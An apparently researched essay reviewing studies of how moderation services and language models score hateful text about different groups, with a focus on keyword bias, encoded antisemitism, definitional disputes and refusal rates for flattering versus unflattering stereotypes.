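| Target | Perspective | Llama Guard 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 3% | 2% |
| Gay people | 5% | 1% |
| Muslims | 5% | 1% |
| Trans people | 15% | 5% |
| Women | 38% | 17% |
| Immigrants | 42% | 21% |
| Disabled people | 45% | 7% |

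Part of Perspective's gap came from how it scored the group names. When Jin and colleagues subtracted each name's average effect from the scores, the share of hate that Perspective missed fell from 45% to 25% for disabled people and from 38% to 22% for women. The same correction barely changed Llama Guard's results, because most of its scores were close to 0 or 1.

Perspective did worst on disabled people, whom Americans stereotype as warm but not very competent. If filters mainly missed attacks on groups seen as competent, disabled people should have been near the top of this table. But none of the seven groups is a typical target of envy, so the test doesn't measure how filters treat envied groups.

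Naming a group can also lower a score. *Socially Responsible Hate Speech Detection* (Vargas, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that flagged a warning about being robbed in a Canadian neighbourhood but passed the same warning about a Mexican one. The classifier missed the accusation that fits a familiar stereotype. One example is weak evidence, and this stereotype is contemptuous, but a classifier might for the same reason miss a familiar accusation that a group seen as powerful is scheming.

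Keyword bias makes a filter more likely to catch an envious post that names Jews openly, since the name may raise a politely worded accusation's score above the threshold. It doesn't help the filter catch encoded content. Naming Asians may also raise an accusation's score by less, because filters treat their name as a weaker sign of harmful content.

### The same sentences about 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran a much larger matched-sentence test, with over 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups. Of the sentences, 958,500 were hateful and the rest were positive or neutral. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named a group and said something hostile about it. The researchers then added endings that ranged from mild suggestions of exclusion to calls for violence.

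They gave the sentences to seven systems. Three were dedicated tools: Perspective and the moderation services of OpenAI and the French company Mistral. The other four were general language models, which the researchers asked to rate hate speech: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Averaged over all seven, the scores for the hateful sentences were highest for sexual orientation and lowest for interest groups, such as animal rights activists:

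| Category of group | Mean score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.822 |
| Race | 0.786 |
| Gender | 0.769 |
| Religion | 0.737 |
| Disability | 0.719 |
| Occupation | 0.696 |
| Migration | 0.686 |
| Age | 0.599 |
| Class | 0.576 |
| Ideology | 0.557 |
| Education | 0.557 |
| Interest group | 0.500 |

The categories near the top are mostly protected characteristics, which could explain much of the ranking without stereotypes. The choice of names also matters. In the full list of groups, slurs make up five of the eight names for sexual orientation and six of the nine for gender, while the class names include some disparaging ones but nothing comparable. Sentences with the most severe anti-Black slur scored between 0.810 and 1.0, so a category full of slurs will have a high average even if the filters score its neutral names the same as "poor people".

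The systems also disagreed with each other. Sentences about Asians averaged 0.999 on Mistral's moderation service and 0.627 on Perspective. Those about Christians averaged 0.970 on Mistral's service and 0.588 on both Perspective and GPT-4o. But Mistral's service and Perspective both scored attacks on these two groups above their averages for all groups, which were 0.943 and 0.514. Scores therefore depend heavily on the system, but these figures don't show that either group gets less protection than others.

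Comparing two groups within the same system is more informative:

| System | Christians | "Woke people" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.814 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 |

All six systems scored the same hostile sentences higher when they were about Christians, whom Americans see as competent and warm, than when they were about a political group that hate-speech rules don't usually protect. So high status does not always lower a score, at least in this kind of comparison.

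A better comparison would vary a group's status while holding constant whether hate-speech rules protect it. Fasching and Lelkes tested groups suited to this, including rich people, the elite and one-percenters alongside poor people and beggars, and Ivy League students alongside community college students and high school dropouts. Hate-speech rules mostly don't protect any of these groups. If filters are more lenient toward attacks on high-status groups, "rich people" should score lower than "poor people" in the same sentence. But Fasching and Lelkes discuss class and education as category averages, which combine high- and low-status groups. They did not release the sentences, to avoid spreading hateful material, so other researchers would have to build a similar set to make the comparison.

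Even that comparison would test only the effect of a group's position, because the content is not envious. The sample phrases in the paper describe groups as violent, diseased, criminal or lazy. A few describe a threat to jobs or to the country, but none describes the group as clever or secretly in control. The sentences are even less like a typical conspiracy post because each hostile phrase appears once by itself and 70 times with an ending that suggests or demands action against the group. A filter can do well on such sentences by recognising incitement and still miss a calm claim that some group runs the banks.

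The positive sentences provide some evidence about envied groups. When Fasching and Lelkes put slurs into otherwise friendly sentences, those with the most severe anti-Black slur averaged 0.616, those with an antisemitic slur 0.526 and those with homophobic slurs 0.519. So the filters did not, on average, score sentences with a slur for Jews lower than those with slurs for gay people. But most envious posts lack a signal as explicit as a slur.

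The general language models gave a yes-or-no answer along with each score, and the score at which "yes" became more likely than "no" varied by group. For Mistral Large, it was about 0.4 for Christians and 0.5 for Asians, so the model would probably flag a sentence scoring 0.45 if it was about Christians but not if it was about Asians. OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services used fixed cut-offs of about 0.40 and 0.63, so any unequal treatment by these services had to come from the scores.

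There is also no human standard for judging which scores were right. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching and Lelkes are extending the study to compare the systems' scores with people's judgements. That could show whether people, too, think an insult is worse when it targets Christians than when it targets "woke people".

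### Five commercial services

Template sentences are much blunter than most real posts. For their audit, Hartmann and colleagues therefore also used four existing datasets, sending over five million queries to services run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw between March and August 2024. Civil Comments contains mostly explicit abuse. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) consists of real posts chosen for their implied stereotypes, and ToxiGen of largely machine-written sentences that avoid obvious hate words. The services missed far more hate when it was implicit:

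| Service | Missed in Civil Comments | Missed in SBIC | Missed in ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 25% | 52% |
| Google Natural Language | 2% | 22% | 36% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 28% | 42% | 64% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 26% | 53% | about 54% |
| Perspective | 21% | 55% | 75% |

The OpenAI miss rate for ToxiGen is corrected from the 33.2% printed in the paper. Half of the texts were hateful, so a service that missed 33.2% of those and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others would have been right 81% of the time, but the paper reports 70.3%. A miss rate of about 54% fits the reported accuracy. *Watching the Watchers*, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer's earlier version of the audit, gave 56%.

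Google's service missed few harmful texts because it flagged so much, including 58% of the harmless texts in Civil Comments. Some of Perspective's misses came from the threshold. On ToxiGen, a randomly chosen hateful text had an 83% chance of getting a higher Perspective score than a randomly chosen harmless one, but most hateful texts still scored below the threshold. A platform with a lower threshold would have caught more of them.

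Envious posts are often implicit, so these results make it likely that filters miss many of them. But contemptuous posts can be implicit too, and none of the datasets separates envious posts from contemptuous ones. A filter that missed half of all implicit hate would miss envious posts more often than slurs, even if it detected implicit envy and implicit contempt equally well.

Moderation services' errors don't follow how competent each group is perceived to be. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services tended to miss hate against Asians, Latinos and disabled people, and to over-flag texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. American surveys rate Asians and Jews as similarly competent, yet the services erred in opposite directions on the two groups. In one extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jews, although half were harmless. Hartmann and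 colleagues suspect that the services' training data contained too few hateful posts about Asians and Latinos, which would also explain why naming those groups didn't raise a text's score.

The matched sentences in the audit show the same split. These are average scores, across the services, for a harmless sentence of the form "Being Asian is fun":

| Group named | Average score |
|---|---|
| Female | 0.16 |
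| Male | 0.18 |
| Asian | 0.21 |
| Latinx | 0.24 |
| Straight | 0.25 |
| Black | 0.31 |
| LGBTQIA+ | 0.31 |
| White | 0.33 |
| Christian | 0.36 |
| Jewish | 0.40 |
| Muslim | 0.42 |

Asian, white, Christian and Jewish people all rank high for competence in the American telephone survey, but their scores here range from 0.21 to 0.40. In the full test, most minority names scored higher than the majority name they replaced, so sentences about white people, Christians, men and straight people usually scored lower. This is weak evidence of leniency towards attacks on high-status groups, because the differences were mostly small and were generally larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, which already score high whichever group they name. Amazon's service, for example, scored harmless sentences about Jews and Muslims higher than those about Christians, but the difference disappeared in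 hateful sentences. A filter can therefore wrongly flag more harmless sentences about a minority without catching more of the hateful ones.

The matched HateXplain sentences include at least one accusation that a group runs the government, but Hartmann and colleagues averaged its score with those of all the others. A separate result for such sentences would come closer to testing the hypothesis than anything else in the audit.

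The audit also provides some evidence that praise can help hateful text get past moderation. Hartmann and colleagues hid words from the services to estimate how much each word contributed to a score. In hateful ToxiGen texts that the services had missed, favourable words such as "lucky", "brave" and "respect" lowered the score. Two of the researchers examined 1,086 misses and attributed 4% to 9% of each service's misses to positive words, and 19% to 28% to implicit hate. Words like "clever" or "successful" in an envious post might have the same effect, but the audit did not test them.

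In 8% to 15% of the misses, the text described its target indirectly or used an unfamiliar name, so the service had no group name it could recognize. Some of the misses may not have been mistakes, since the two researchers judged 7% to 12% of these texts not hateful and were unsure about another 12% to 18%.

### Stronger stereotypes are easier to detect

Jin and colleagues also examined whether a filter's accuracy depends on the stereotype in a sentence. They used a language model that judges whether one statement implies or contradicts another. For each sentence, it estimated the probability that the text implied or contradicted warmth towards the group, and did the same for coldness:

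warmth = P(implies warmth) + P(contradicts coldness) − P(contradicts warmth) − P(implies coldness)

They calculated competence the same way, so both scores run from −2 to 2. Then they sorted the sentences into ten clusters and measured how far each cluster's centre was from zero:

intensity = √(warmth² + competence²)

Perspective classified sentences correctly more often when their cluster was further from zero. The other models showed a similar trend. Perspective was least accurate on sentences that scored near zero on both scales.

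This could explain why filters miss mild stereotypes of any kind, but it doesn't show that they miss envious ones. A contemptuous sentence with a warmth score of −1.2 and a competence score of −0.8 has an intensity of 1.44, and so does an envious sentence with the same warmth and a competence score of +0.8. Filters should detect both equally well if detection depends on intensity, but should do worse on the envious one if they rely on insulting words.

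The sentences are not enough to settle this question, because the hateful ones had similar average competence scores for every group, from −1.32 to −1.06. The clusters also contain harmless sentences, so some of the high accuracy far from zero comes from recognising obvious praise as harmless. Ten clusters are also very few for a correlation.

The emotions in the sentences provide another clue. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 identify the emotion in each sentence and compared how often the filters were right:

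| Emotion | Sentences | Perspective correct | Llama Guard 3 (8B) correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 1,478 | 86% | 97% |
| Anger | 697 | 80% | 95% |
| Fear | 113 | 66% | 82% |

In the stereotype content model, disgust goes with contempt. A conspiracy post is more likely to express fear of what a group might do, and both filters were less accurate on sentences expressing fear. But the accuracy figures combine hateful and harmless sentences, and some of the errors on fear may be harmless sentences about people afraid of being attacked that were wrongly flagged as hateful. Fear was also the dominant emotion in hateful sentences about immigrants and Muslims, so the lower accuracy may be due to the target group rather than the emotion.

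Hateful sentences with a positive emotion would be even more useful for testing whether praise misleads a filter, but the set of more than 4,400 contained only three. Every model missed all three. Three examples are far too few to draw a conclusion about the models, but the small number shows how little this kind of benchmark tests hate that sounds friendly.

### Which of these systems are still in use

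Perspective, which Jin, Fasching, Hartmann and their colleagues all tested, is still running in late 2026 but closes at the end of the year. Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o with several newer generations of models. HateBERT, ToxDect-roberta and Llama Guard 3 can be downloaded, so anyone with a copy can keep using them unchanged. Davani and colleagues trained their classifiers for research, and their results do not describe a particular service.

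The other commercial services may change models while keeping the same name. Hartmann and colleagues tested an older OpenAI moderation model that handled only text, while Fasching and Lelkes tested a later one that also handles images. Amazon and Microsoft did not disclose which model version they were running during the audit, so their customers can't tell whether the 2024 results still apply.

Fasching told the Annenberg School for Communication that Facebook, Instagram and X don't make clear which models they use, though he thought it "highly likely" that they were using or seriously considering these or similar ones. Newer models may have less keyword bias, since the larger version of Llama Guard 3 had less than the smaller one. But the larger version missed 21% of the hateful sentences about immigrants and only 1% of those about Muslims, so a better model can still protect some groups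 much less than others.

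## Antisemitism as a test case

Much hatred of Jews takes the form of claims that they secretly run the banks, the newspapers or the government. These claims express envy, and Jews are also an envied group, since Americans rate them among the most competent. If filters overlook envious stereotypes, we would expect them to miss antisemitic conspiracy theories.

Some antisemitism is contemptuous rather than envious, though. *A Group-Specific Approach to NLP for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) lists stereotypes about Jews that researchers should test language models for. The list includes secret control, greed and the "seemingly benign" idea that Jews are smart and successful, but also the idea that they are dirty. A filter's average score for antisemitic posts therefore mixes results for envious and contemptuous content, so studies that separate kinds of antisemitism are more useful here.

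### Open and encoded antisemitism

Mihaljević and Steffen (2023), in *How toxic is antisemitism?*, ran 3,642 German posts through Perspective. About 3,200 came from Telegram and 400 from Twitter, all from the Covid-19 pandemic. Researchers had already labelled the posts by hand, and about 19% of them expressed or discussed antisemitism. These posts took three main forms:

- Explicit antisemitism is openly about Jews.
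- Encoded antisemitism doesn't mention Jews or Israel, but attacks political or economic elites using stereotypes traditionally applied to Jews.
- Post-Holocaust antisemitism exploits the victims of the Holocaust for a political purpose, for example by equating vaccination rules with Nazi persecution.

Perspective gives a text separate scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, threat and identity attack (a negative or hateful comment about someone because of their identity). Median scores on these five attributes ranged from 0.56 to 0.83 for explicit antisemitism and from 0.29 to 0.53 for encoded antisemitism, and both forms scored highest for identity attack. Posts without any antisemitism had a median identity attack score of 0.33, so Perspective scored encoded posts higher than these, but much lower than explicit ones. A moderator using a threshold of 0.5 would miss more than half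 of the encoded posts and about a third of the explicit ones.

A difference in the amount of criticism of antisemitism probably doesn't explain the gap between the explicit and the encoded posts. The figures include posts that criticise antisemitism, which could distort the comparison because they scored higher than posts supporting it on every attribute except threat. But most of the criticism was on Twitter, and the published percentages imply that Twitter supplied about a fifth of both the explicit and the encoded posts.

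Perspective's toxicity scores could be a very poor guide to a writer's position. A sentence flatly denying that the Holocaust happened scored 0.13, while one condemning the Holocaust for its contempt for humanity scored 0.79.

### Too strict and too lenient at once

Steffen, Pustet and Mihaljević (2024), in *Algorithms Against Antisemitism?*, repeated the test on a much larger collection of English, French and German comments from news sites and social media. Experts had labelled about 3,500 of them as antisemitic and 53,500 as not. Perspective gave three quarters of the antisemitic comments a toxicity score below 0.5. It did better on identity attack, but still scored about 70% of them below 0.7, its recommended threshold at the time.

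An antisemitic comment can be polite, so identity attack is a fairer measure than toxicity. These are the median scores for it:

| | Doesn't name Jews or Israel | Names Jews or Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Not antisemitic | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Antisemitic | 0.49 | 0.64 |

The typical harmless comment that named Jews or Israel scored higher than the typical antisemitic comment that named neither. With a threshold of 0.55, a moderator would flag most of these harmless comments and miss most of the antisemitic comments that named neither. Of the 7,769 comments in the collection that named Jews or Israel without being antisemitic, half scored at least 0.59. Those comments alone would produce about 3,900 false alarms, which is more than the total number of antisemitic comments in the collection.

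Some of those comments may have deserved a high score for another reason, because the experts had judged only whether they were antisemitic. A comment about Israel could insult Muslims, for instance, or describe killing. But Mihaljević and Steffen had shown in an experiment that the names themselves raise scores. They added a hashtag to the end of each of the 679 posts that expressed or discussed antisemitism, and changed nothing else. The German word for "Jews" raised the identity-attack score by 0.20 on average, and "Israel" raised it by 0.13. Adding the word for "Jews" increased the share of posts scoring above 0.5 from 72% to 96%.

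Steffen and colleagues also found high scores for comments defending the people a filter is supposed to protect. One comment, which argued that all human beings are equal whatever their religion, scored 0.78 overall. When Perspective scored each sentence separately, only the one containing the word "Jews" scored above 0.7.

Perspective thus over-flagged harmless comments about Jews and under-flagged indirect attacks on them. The five services that Hartmann and colleagues audited showed similar weaknesses.

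### Why indirect accusations get through

An encoded post typically accuses someone of hidden power, leaves out the word "Jews" and makes its point by insinuation. Under the hypothesis about envious stereotypes, the accusation lowers the score, but the missing name or the indirect wording could lower it just as well.

Encoded posts score lower partly because they don't name Jews. Explicit posts had a median identity-attack score 0.30 higher than encoded ones, and adding the word for "Jews" raised scores by 0.20 on average, so the name alone could account for roughly two thirds of the gap. When Mihaljević and Steffen replaced words for Jews with coded terms in 89 explicitly antisemitic posts, most scores fell, although the accusations were the same. One coded term often raised scores, probably because it contained a hostile adjective.

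However, many antisemitic comments scored low for toxicity even though they named Jews or Israel. In the larger collection, about 2,620 antisemitic comments scored below 0.5, and only 969 of all the antisemitic comments named neither. So at least 1,650 of the low-scoring comments named Jews or Israel, which is about 65% of all the antisemitic comments that did.

The posts about the Holocaust help to separate the effect of the accusation from the effect of the wording. They usually invoke Jews as victims, not as plotters, so they are not envious. Their source should also have raised their scores, because most came from Twitter, where most posts criticised antisemitism and criticism scored high. Yet they scored about the same as encoded posts on insult, threat and toxicity, and their median on identity attack was only 0.10 higher. If the accusation of hidden power were the main reason for low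 scores, these posts should have scored much higher than the encoded ones. The likelier reason is that both kinds of post can make their point without insults or threats.

The stereotypes that Mihaljević and Steffen counted as encoded also include contemptuous comparisons with vermin and disease, so not all the encoded posts were purely envious. In the larger collection, the English words most typical of antisemitic comments included "apartheid", "terrorist" and "occupy", which means many of those comments were about Israel's conduct rather than a secret elite. The finding that three quarters of antisemitic comments had low toxicity scores is therefore weak evidence about conspiracy theories in particular.

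Perspective misses many of the posts that the hypothesis predicts it will miss. But its dependence on names and rude words is enough to explain this, even if it doesn't score accusations of power any more leniently.

### What annotators find hard

Perspective was trained on crowdworkers' ratings, which might be part of the problem. Mihaljević and Steffen found a comment in its published training data that blamed Zionists for a plot to start a world war. Fifty-four crowdworkers had rated the comment, and its average toxicity was 0.33. A classifier trained on that label would learn to treat such a comment as mostly harmless. This is only one comment, and nobody has measured how often crowdworkers made such judgements, but the low rating is the kind of leniency the hypothesis predicts.

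Jikeli, Cavar and Miehling (2019), in *Annotating Antisemitic Online Content. Towards an Applicable Definition of Antisemitism*, argue that general labels such as "toxic" or "hate speech" don't capture antisemitism well. Someone can claim that Jews are rich or run the media without abusing any individual Jew. Their guidelines therefore spell out the traditional stereotypes, and annotators record a tweet's tone separately from whether it is antisemitic. An annotator can mark a tweet that calls Jews naturally intelligent as both favourable and antisemitic. General hate-speech datasets could copy this simple safeguard to keep praise from hiding a stereotype.

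Even with these guidelines, trained annotators disagreed. They had all taken a course on antisemitism and spent an average of two minutes on each tweet. Of 172 tweets containing "Jew" or a related word, one annotator labelled 31 antisemitic or probably antisemitic, and the other labelled 21. They mostly differed because one had not understood the context or had lost concentration, and seldom because they interpreted the definition differently. In one exchange about a school shooting, a user pointed out that many Jews lived in the area. One annotator thought the user was suggesting that Jews had suppressed the news. On a closer look, the user was probably offering evidence that the gunman had a racist motive.

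Background knowledge matters more in such cases than sympathy for Jews. An annotator who has never heard of a conspiracy theory can't recognise an allusion to it, however much she cares about the people it targets. One of the four annotators in the study was Jewish, and she labelled slightly fewer tweets as antisemitic than the non-Jewish annotator she was paired with.

*Antisemitic Messages?* (Jikeli, Karali and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger dataset of tweets, which eight experts labeled in pairs. An expert who called a tweet antisemitic had to choose the part of the definition that applied, and could record that she disagreed with the definition in that case. Before discussion, the pairs had a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. After discussion, they agreed on almost all the tweets, and the researchers left out the rest. This makes the labels more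 reliable but also removes some of the hardest tweets, so a classifier may do better on this dataset than on Twitter.

The final dataset has 6,941 tweets, of which 18% are antisemitic. Of the tweets found by searching for a common slur against Jews, only 34% are antisemitic, and many of the others condemn the slur. A filter that flagged every tweet containing the slur would therefore produce more false alarms than correct flags.

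### Disputes over the definition

Most of these datasets use the working definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body. The definition describes antisemitism as a way of seeing Jews that can be expressed as hatred of them, and gives examples, several of them about Israel. Jikeli, Cavar and Miehling prefer it because its authors worked closely with major Jewish organisations, and because it covers contemporary antisemitism and includes many examples. More than 30 governments and international organisations had endorsed it by 2023. Its supporters can also point out that people who hate Jews often direct their hatred at Israel, so a definition that left Israel out would miss a lot of antisemitism.

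Critics of the IHRA definition of antisemitism worry about free speech, and Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) describe their main objection in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*. According to one of the definition's examples, calling the existence of Israel a racist endeavour can be antisemitic because it denies Jews the right to self-determination. The definition also states that criticism of Israel is not antisemitic if it is similar to criticism of other countries. Some people find these statements contradictory, and others don't accept that the example is antisemitic. A Palestinian who believes that the founding of Israel wronged her family might call its existence a racist endeavour without any hostility to Jews.

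The rival Jerusalem Declaration defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews" and identifies kinds of criticism of Israel that are not antisemitic in themselves. Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026), in *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, object that this definition is hard to apply to large numbers of posts, because it depends on context and intentions that a text often doesn't reveal. That is a good reason for a programmer to prefer the IHRA's definition, but it doesn't make that definition correct, because a simpler rule will misjudge some posts if their meaning depends on context.

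The definition of antisemitism can change the results considerably. Wiedemann and Wehrend counted 26 categories of antisemitism in German posts from the three months before and after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. After the attacks, the most common category on Facebook was accusing Israel of genocide against the Palestinians. They acknowledge that a growing number of observers think the war in Gaza has met the criteria for genocide, but argue that this was probably not yet true in the months they studied. Someone who disagrees would regard many of those posts as ordinary political speech and think a filter was right to allow them.

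The dispute matters less for accusations of secret power. For its own tests, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) uses only the types of antisemitism that both definitions recognise, including the myth of a Jewish world conspiracy. Many posts about power are still hard to classify because they fall somewhere between the political claim, true or false, that a pro-Israel lobby group influenced a vote in Congress and the conspiracy theory that Jews decide how Congress votes.

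### What language models catch

Better labels produce better classifiers. Steffen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, a now-obsolete OpenAI model, on about 18,500 English comments labelled by experts. It found 79% of the antisemitic comments in a separate test set, and 76% of the comments it flagged were antisemitic. It also found 79% of the antisemitic comments about two news events that were not in its training data. Many of the antisemitic comments in the dataset are implicit, so a classifier can learn to recognise such content if its labels include it. But the researchers had excluded comments that are antisemitic only in context, and a classifier that is given one comment at a time would probably miss many of those.

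Without special training, models did worse on tweets. Patel and colleagues gave eight open models the IHRA's definition and tested them on 11,315 tweets from an extended version of the Jikeli team's dataset. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored an F1 of 0.66. In a sample of 260 tweets that all eight models had misjudged, most false alarms involved an offensive tone or words associated with stereotypes, and most misses were quotations or news reports. Language models, too, can react to a word instead of the sentence around it, as when they flagged a tweet about a baseball player whose nickname resembles a slur.

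Some of the models' apparent misses may be correct answers. In one case, a tweet reported that a Palestinian journalist had lost her job for supporting her people and exposing Israeli crimes. Nothing in its wording attacks Jews. Annotators had labelled it antisemitic, but they could open links and read replies, while the models saw only the text.

Newer models are more accurate. Wiedemann and Wehrend tested 15 open models, some from 2026, on 803 German posts from Facebook and Telegram. The best model, Google's Gemma 4 31b, found 80% of the antisemitic posts, and 86% of the posts it flagged were antisemitic. Most older models improved when they were also given the name of each post's author, which helps distinguish a newspaper reporting on antisemitism from someone endorsing it. The newest models gained little from the name and could apparently make that distinction from the text.

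The study is especially useful because it separates accusations of power from other kinds of antisemitism. Wiedemann and Wehrend published detailed results for gpt-oss 120b, an open OpenAI model. Here "found" means the share of posts in a category that the model assigned to it, and "correct" means the share of its assignments that were right. The kappa figures show how well two human coders agreed:

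| Content of the post | Posts | Found | Correct | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and conspiracy | 121 | 72% | 77% | 0.58 |
| Insults | 13 | 54% | 18% | 0.56 |
| Lies and deceit | 14 | 36% | 42% | 0.30 |
| Immorality | 21 | 33% | 41% | 0.32 |
| Inherent evil | 31 | 42% | 32% | 0.38 |
| Israel accused of genocide | 61 | 75% | 69% | 0.82 |
| Israel or Jews likened to Nazis | 21 | 76% | 67% | 0.92 |

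In this table, gpt-oss found a larger share of accusations of power than of insults, and the human coders agreed slightly better about accusations of power. This suggests that they are not unusually hard to recognise. Both the model and the coders had much more trouble with claims that Jews are dishonest or immoral, which portray Jews as cold but don't address their competence.

This is some of the most direct evidence against the hypothesis, but it has limits. Thirteen insults are too few for a reliable comparison. When the model put a post in the wrong category, it may still have flagged the post as another kind of antisemitism rather than missed it. Wiedemann and Wehrend also used language models to find some of the posts, so the test probably contains too few that models can't recognise. Every post contained a word for Jews, Israel or Zionism, so the results show that gpt-oss can often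 recognise an accusation of power when such a word is present, but not whether it would recognise the same accusation in encoded form.

Models may also need definitions of what they are meant to detect. Halevy and colleagues used 4,410 reports of incidents at American universities from the AMCHA Initiative, a group that campaigns against antisemitism. Its staff find incidents through news, social media and public submissions, then check each one, write a short description and assign it to categories. Even without a definition, GPT-4o recognised 94% of the reports as describing antisemitism. It was less good at identifying "historical antisemitism", the category that includes the conspiracy myth, but its F1 score there rose from 62% to 75% when the prompt defined the categories. For physical assault, the definitions made almost no difference (87% and 88%).

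One interpretation is that GPT-4o contained information about the conspiracy myth but didn't use it reliably until the prompt mentioned the myth. But "historical antisemitism" is also a vaguer label than "physical assault", so a definition would help more with it even if this interpretation is wrong. The reports are also easier to interpret than social media posts, since someone has already explained what happened.

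### Comparing Jews with other groups

To show that models protect Jews less well than they protect other groups, researchers need to test the same models on several groups. *Eureka* (2024), a broad evaluation of large models, did this with sentences from ToxiGen. GPT-4o judged 86.1% of all sentences correctly but only 75% of those about Jews. Almost all models had a gap of more than 10 percentage points for Jews, and no other group had a large gap across so many models.

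This low accuracy could mean that the models passed too many hateful sentences about Jews, as the hypothesis predicts, or that they flagged too many harmless ones. False alarms are a realistic possibility, because Sachdeva and Boudol found that most of the newer models they tested were stricter about comments on Jews than about comments in general. Developers have since replaced the models in *Eureka*, and ToxiGen doesn't separate accusations of power from other stereotypes.

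*GPT is Not an Annotator* (2024) tested whether 20 publicly available language models associate antisemitic stereotypes with Jews, using stereotypes that Jewish people had identified. On average, the models preferred the version of a statement that applied a stereotype to Jews over the version about non-Jews 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a model with no preference. The bias was stronger for Jewish women, at 84%. These models are now old, and the test doesn't measure how often a chatbot would make such a claim to a user.

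## What tuned language models refuse, repeat and let pass

A chatbot both writes and judges text, so a gap in its tuning can produce new stereotypes as well as let old ones through. Researchers look for such gaps by making the same request about different groups and counting how often the model refuses.

### How tuning could protect some groups better than others

Developers tune models with people's preferences, written rules and examples of harmful requests paired with suitable replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, mentions crowd workers who choose between answers and try to provoke bad ones.

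Lenient raters and gaps in the rules can make a model lenient, but so can having too few training examples about a group. This can happen even if every rater is fair, and regardless of how powerful anyone thinks the group is. Suppose a developer collects 2,000 requests for insults about Muslims and 20 about Taoists, and trains a model to refuse them all. The model may learn to refuse whenever the word "Muslim" appears near anything hostile. It will then refuse most attacks on Muslims, along with some harmless requests about them, but let many attacks on Taoists through.

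Al Hasan and Biswas think uneven training data is the most likely reason for the differences they found between groups, because models from several unrelated developers protected some groups more than others. They couldn't check this explanation because they studied only the models' behaviour.

For *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) looked for jokes that disparage white people and the rich, but found a similar shortage in existing data. Their final set of 737 jokes has 119 about Black people, 55 about Jews, and none about white or rich people. If developers use similar sources, their models will have few examples for learning to recognise attacks on white or rich people, but plenty for attacks on Jews. The hypothesis about envious stereotypes, however, predicts that models will be lenient about attacks on Jews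 too.

A model might also respond to warmth and competence directly. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) had three small models write messages from imaginary users with traits such as "friendly and meticulous". They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover those traits from the models' internal activity. The best probes scored roughly 75 to 90 out of 100 for warmth and 75 to 85 for competence. The models' impressions predicted the quality of their replies. But these were impressions of the user, not of a group under attack, and the experiment didn't test whether they affect refusals.

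### Flattering stereotypes get through more easily

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven models about 45,000 prompts covering nine kinds of bias. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and two versions of Grok 4.1. All the authors work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety tools and so benefits if developers' own tuning looks inadequate.

In one of their seven tasks, the model reads a sentence with a group's name missing and picks the name from a list. For example, it might have to say which of four Indian castes a "pure and sacred" person belonged to. The stereotyped answer is Brahmin, the priestly caste at the top of the ritual ranking. Other sentences use words such as "polluted", for which the stereotyped answer is Chamar, a caste that others traditionally treated as untouchable. These are the average shares of prompts that the models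 refused:

| Kind of bias | Unflattering description | Flattering description |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 13.6% | 3.4% |
| Political party or ideology | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Religion | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Caste | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| Gender | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Social class | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The models refused unflattering descriptions more often than flattering ones for every kind of bias. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to tuning that penalises overt insults but does not similarly penalise crediting privileged groups with good qualities. People also often fail to notice prejudice in compliments.

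However, the models rarely refused either kind of prompt. They declined only 8.7% of the unflattering caste prompts, so Kumar and colleagues exaggerate when they say that tuning "blocks" the link between Chamars and pollution. When the models answered, they nearly always chose the stereotyped group.

To measure this, the researchers use a stereotype score:

stereotype score = stereotyped choices ÷ prompts answered

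If a model refuses 20 of 100 prompts and gives the stereotyped answer to 72 of the other 80, its score is 0.9. A model that refuses 90 prompts and gives the stereotyped answer to 9 of the other 10 also scores 0.9, although its users see 9 stereotypes instead of 72. The score is therefore only useful alongside the refusal rate, which the researchers report separately.

Kumar and colleagues treat a score of 0.5 as neutral, which is right for a choice between two groups, but random choice among four castes would score 0.25. The mistake makes little difference for the missing-name task, where every model scored about 0.99. It matters more for a task with three possible endings to a story, where random choice would score 0.33, so a score of 0.38 is slightly stereotyped rather than anti-stereotyped.

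A score of 0.99 doesn't prove that a model treats the stereotype as true. The task is to give the most "contextually logical" name, and some sentences describe how other people regarded someone. "Brahmin", for example, is a reasonable answer to a question about whom a caste society considered pure. Psychologists' surveys of how society views a group have the same ambiguity.

The difference in refusals is better supported than the paper's main claim that tuning shifts stereotypes from obvious tests of bias to less obvious ones. Four of the seven models still had higher average stereotype scores on the obvious tests. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, scored 0.85 on the obvious tests and 0.47 on the less obvious ones.

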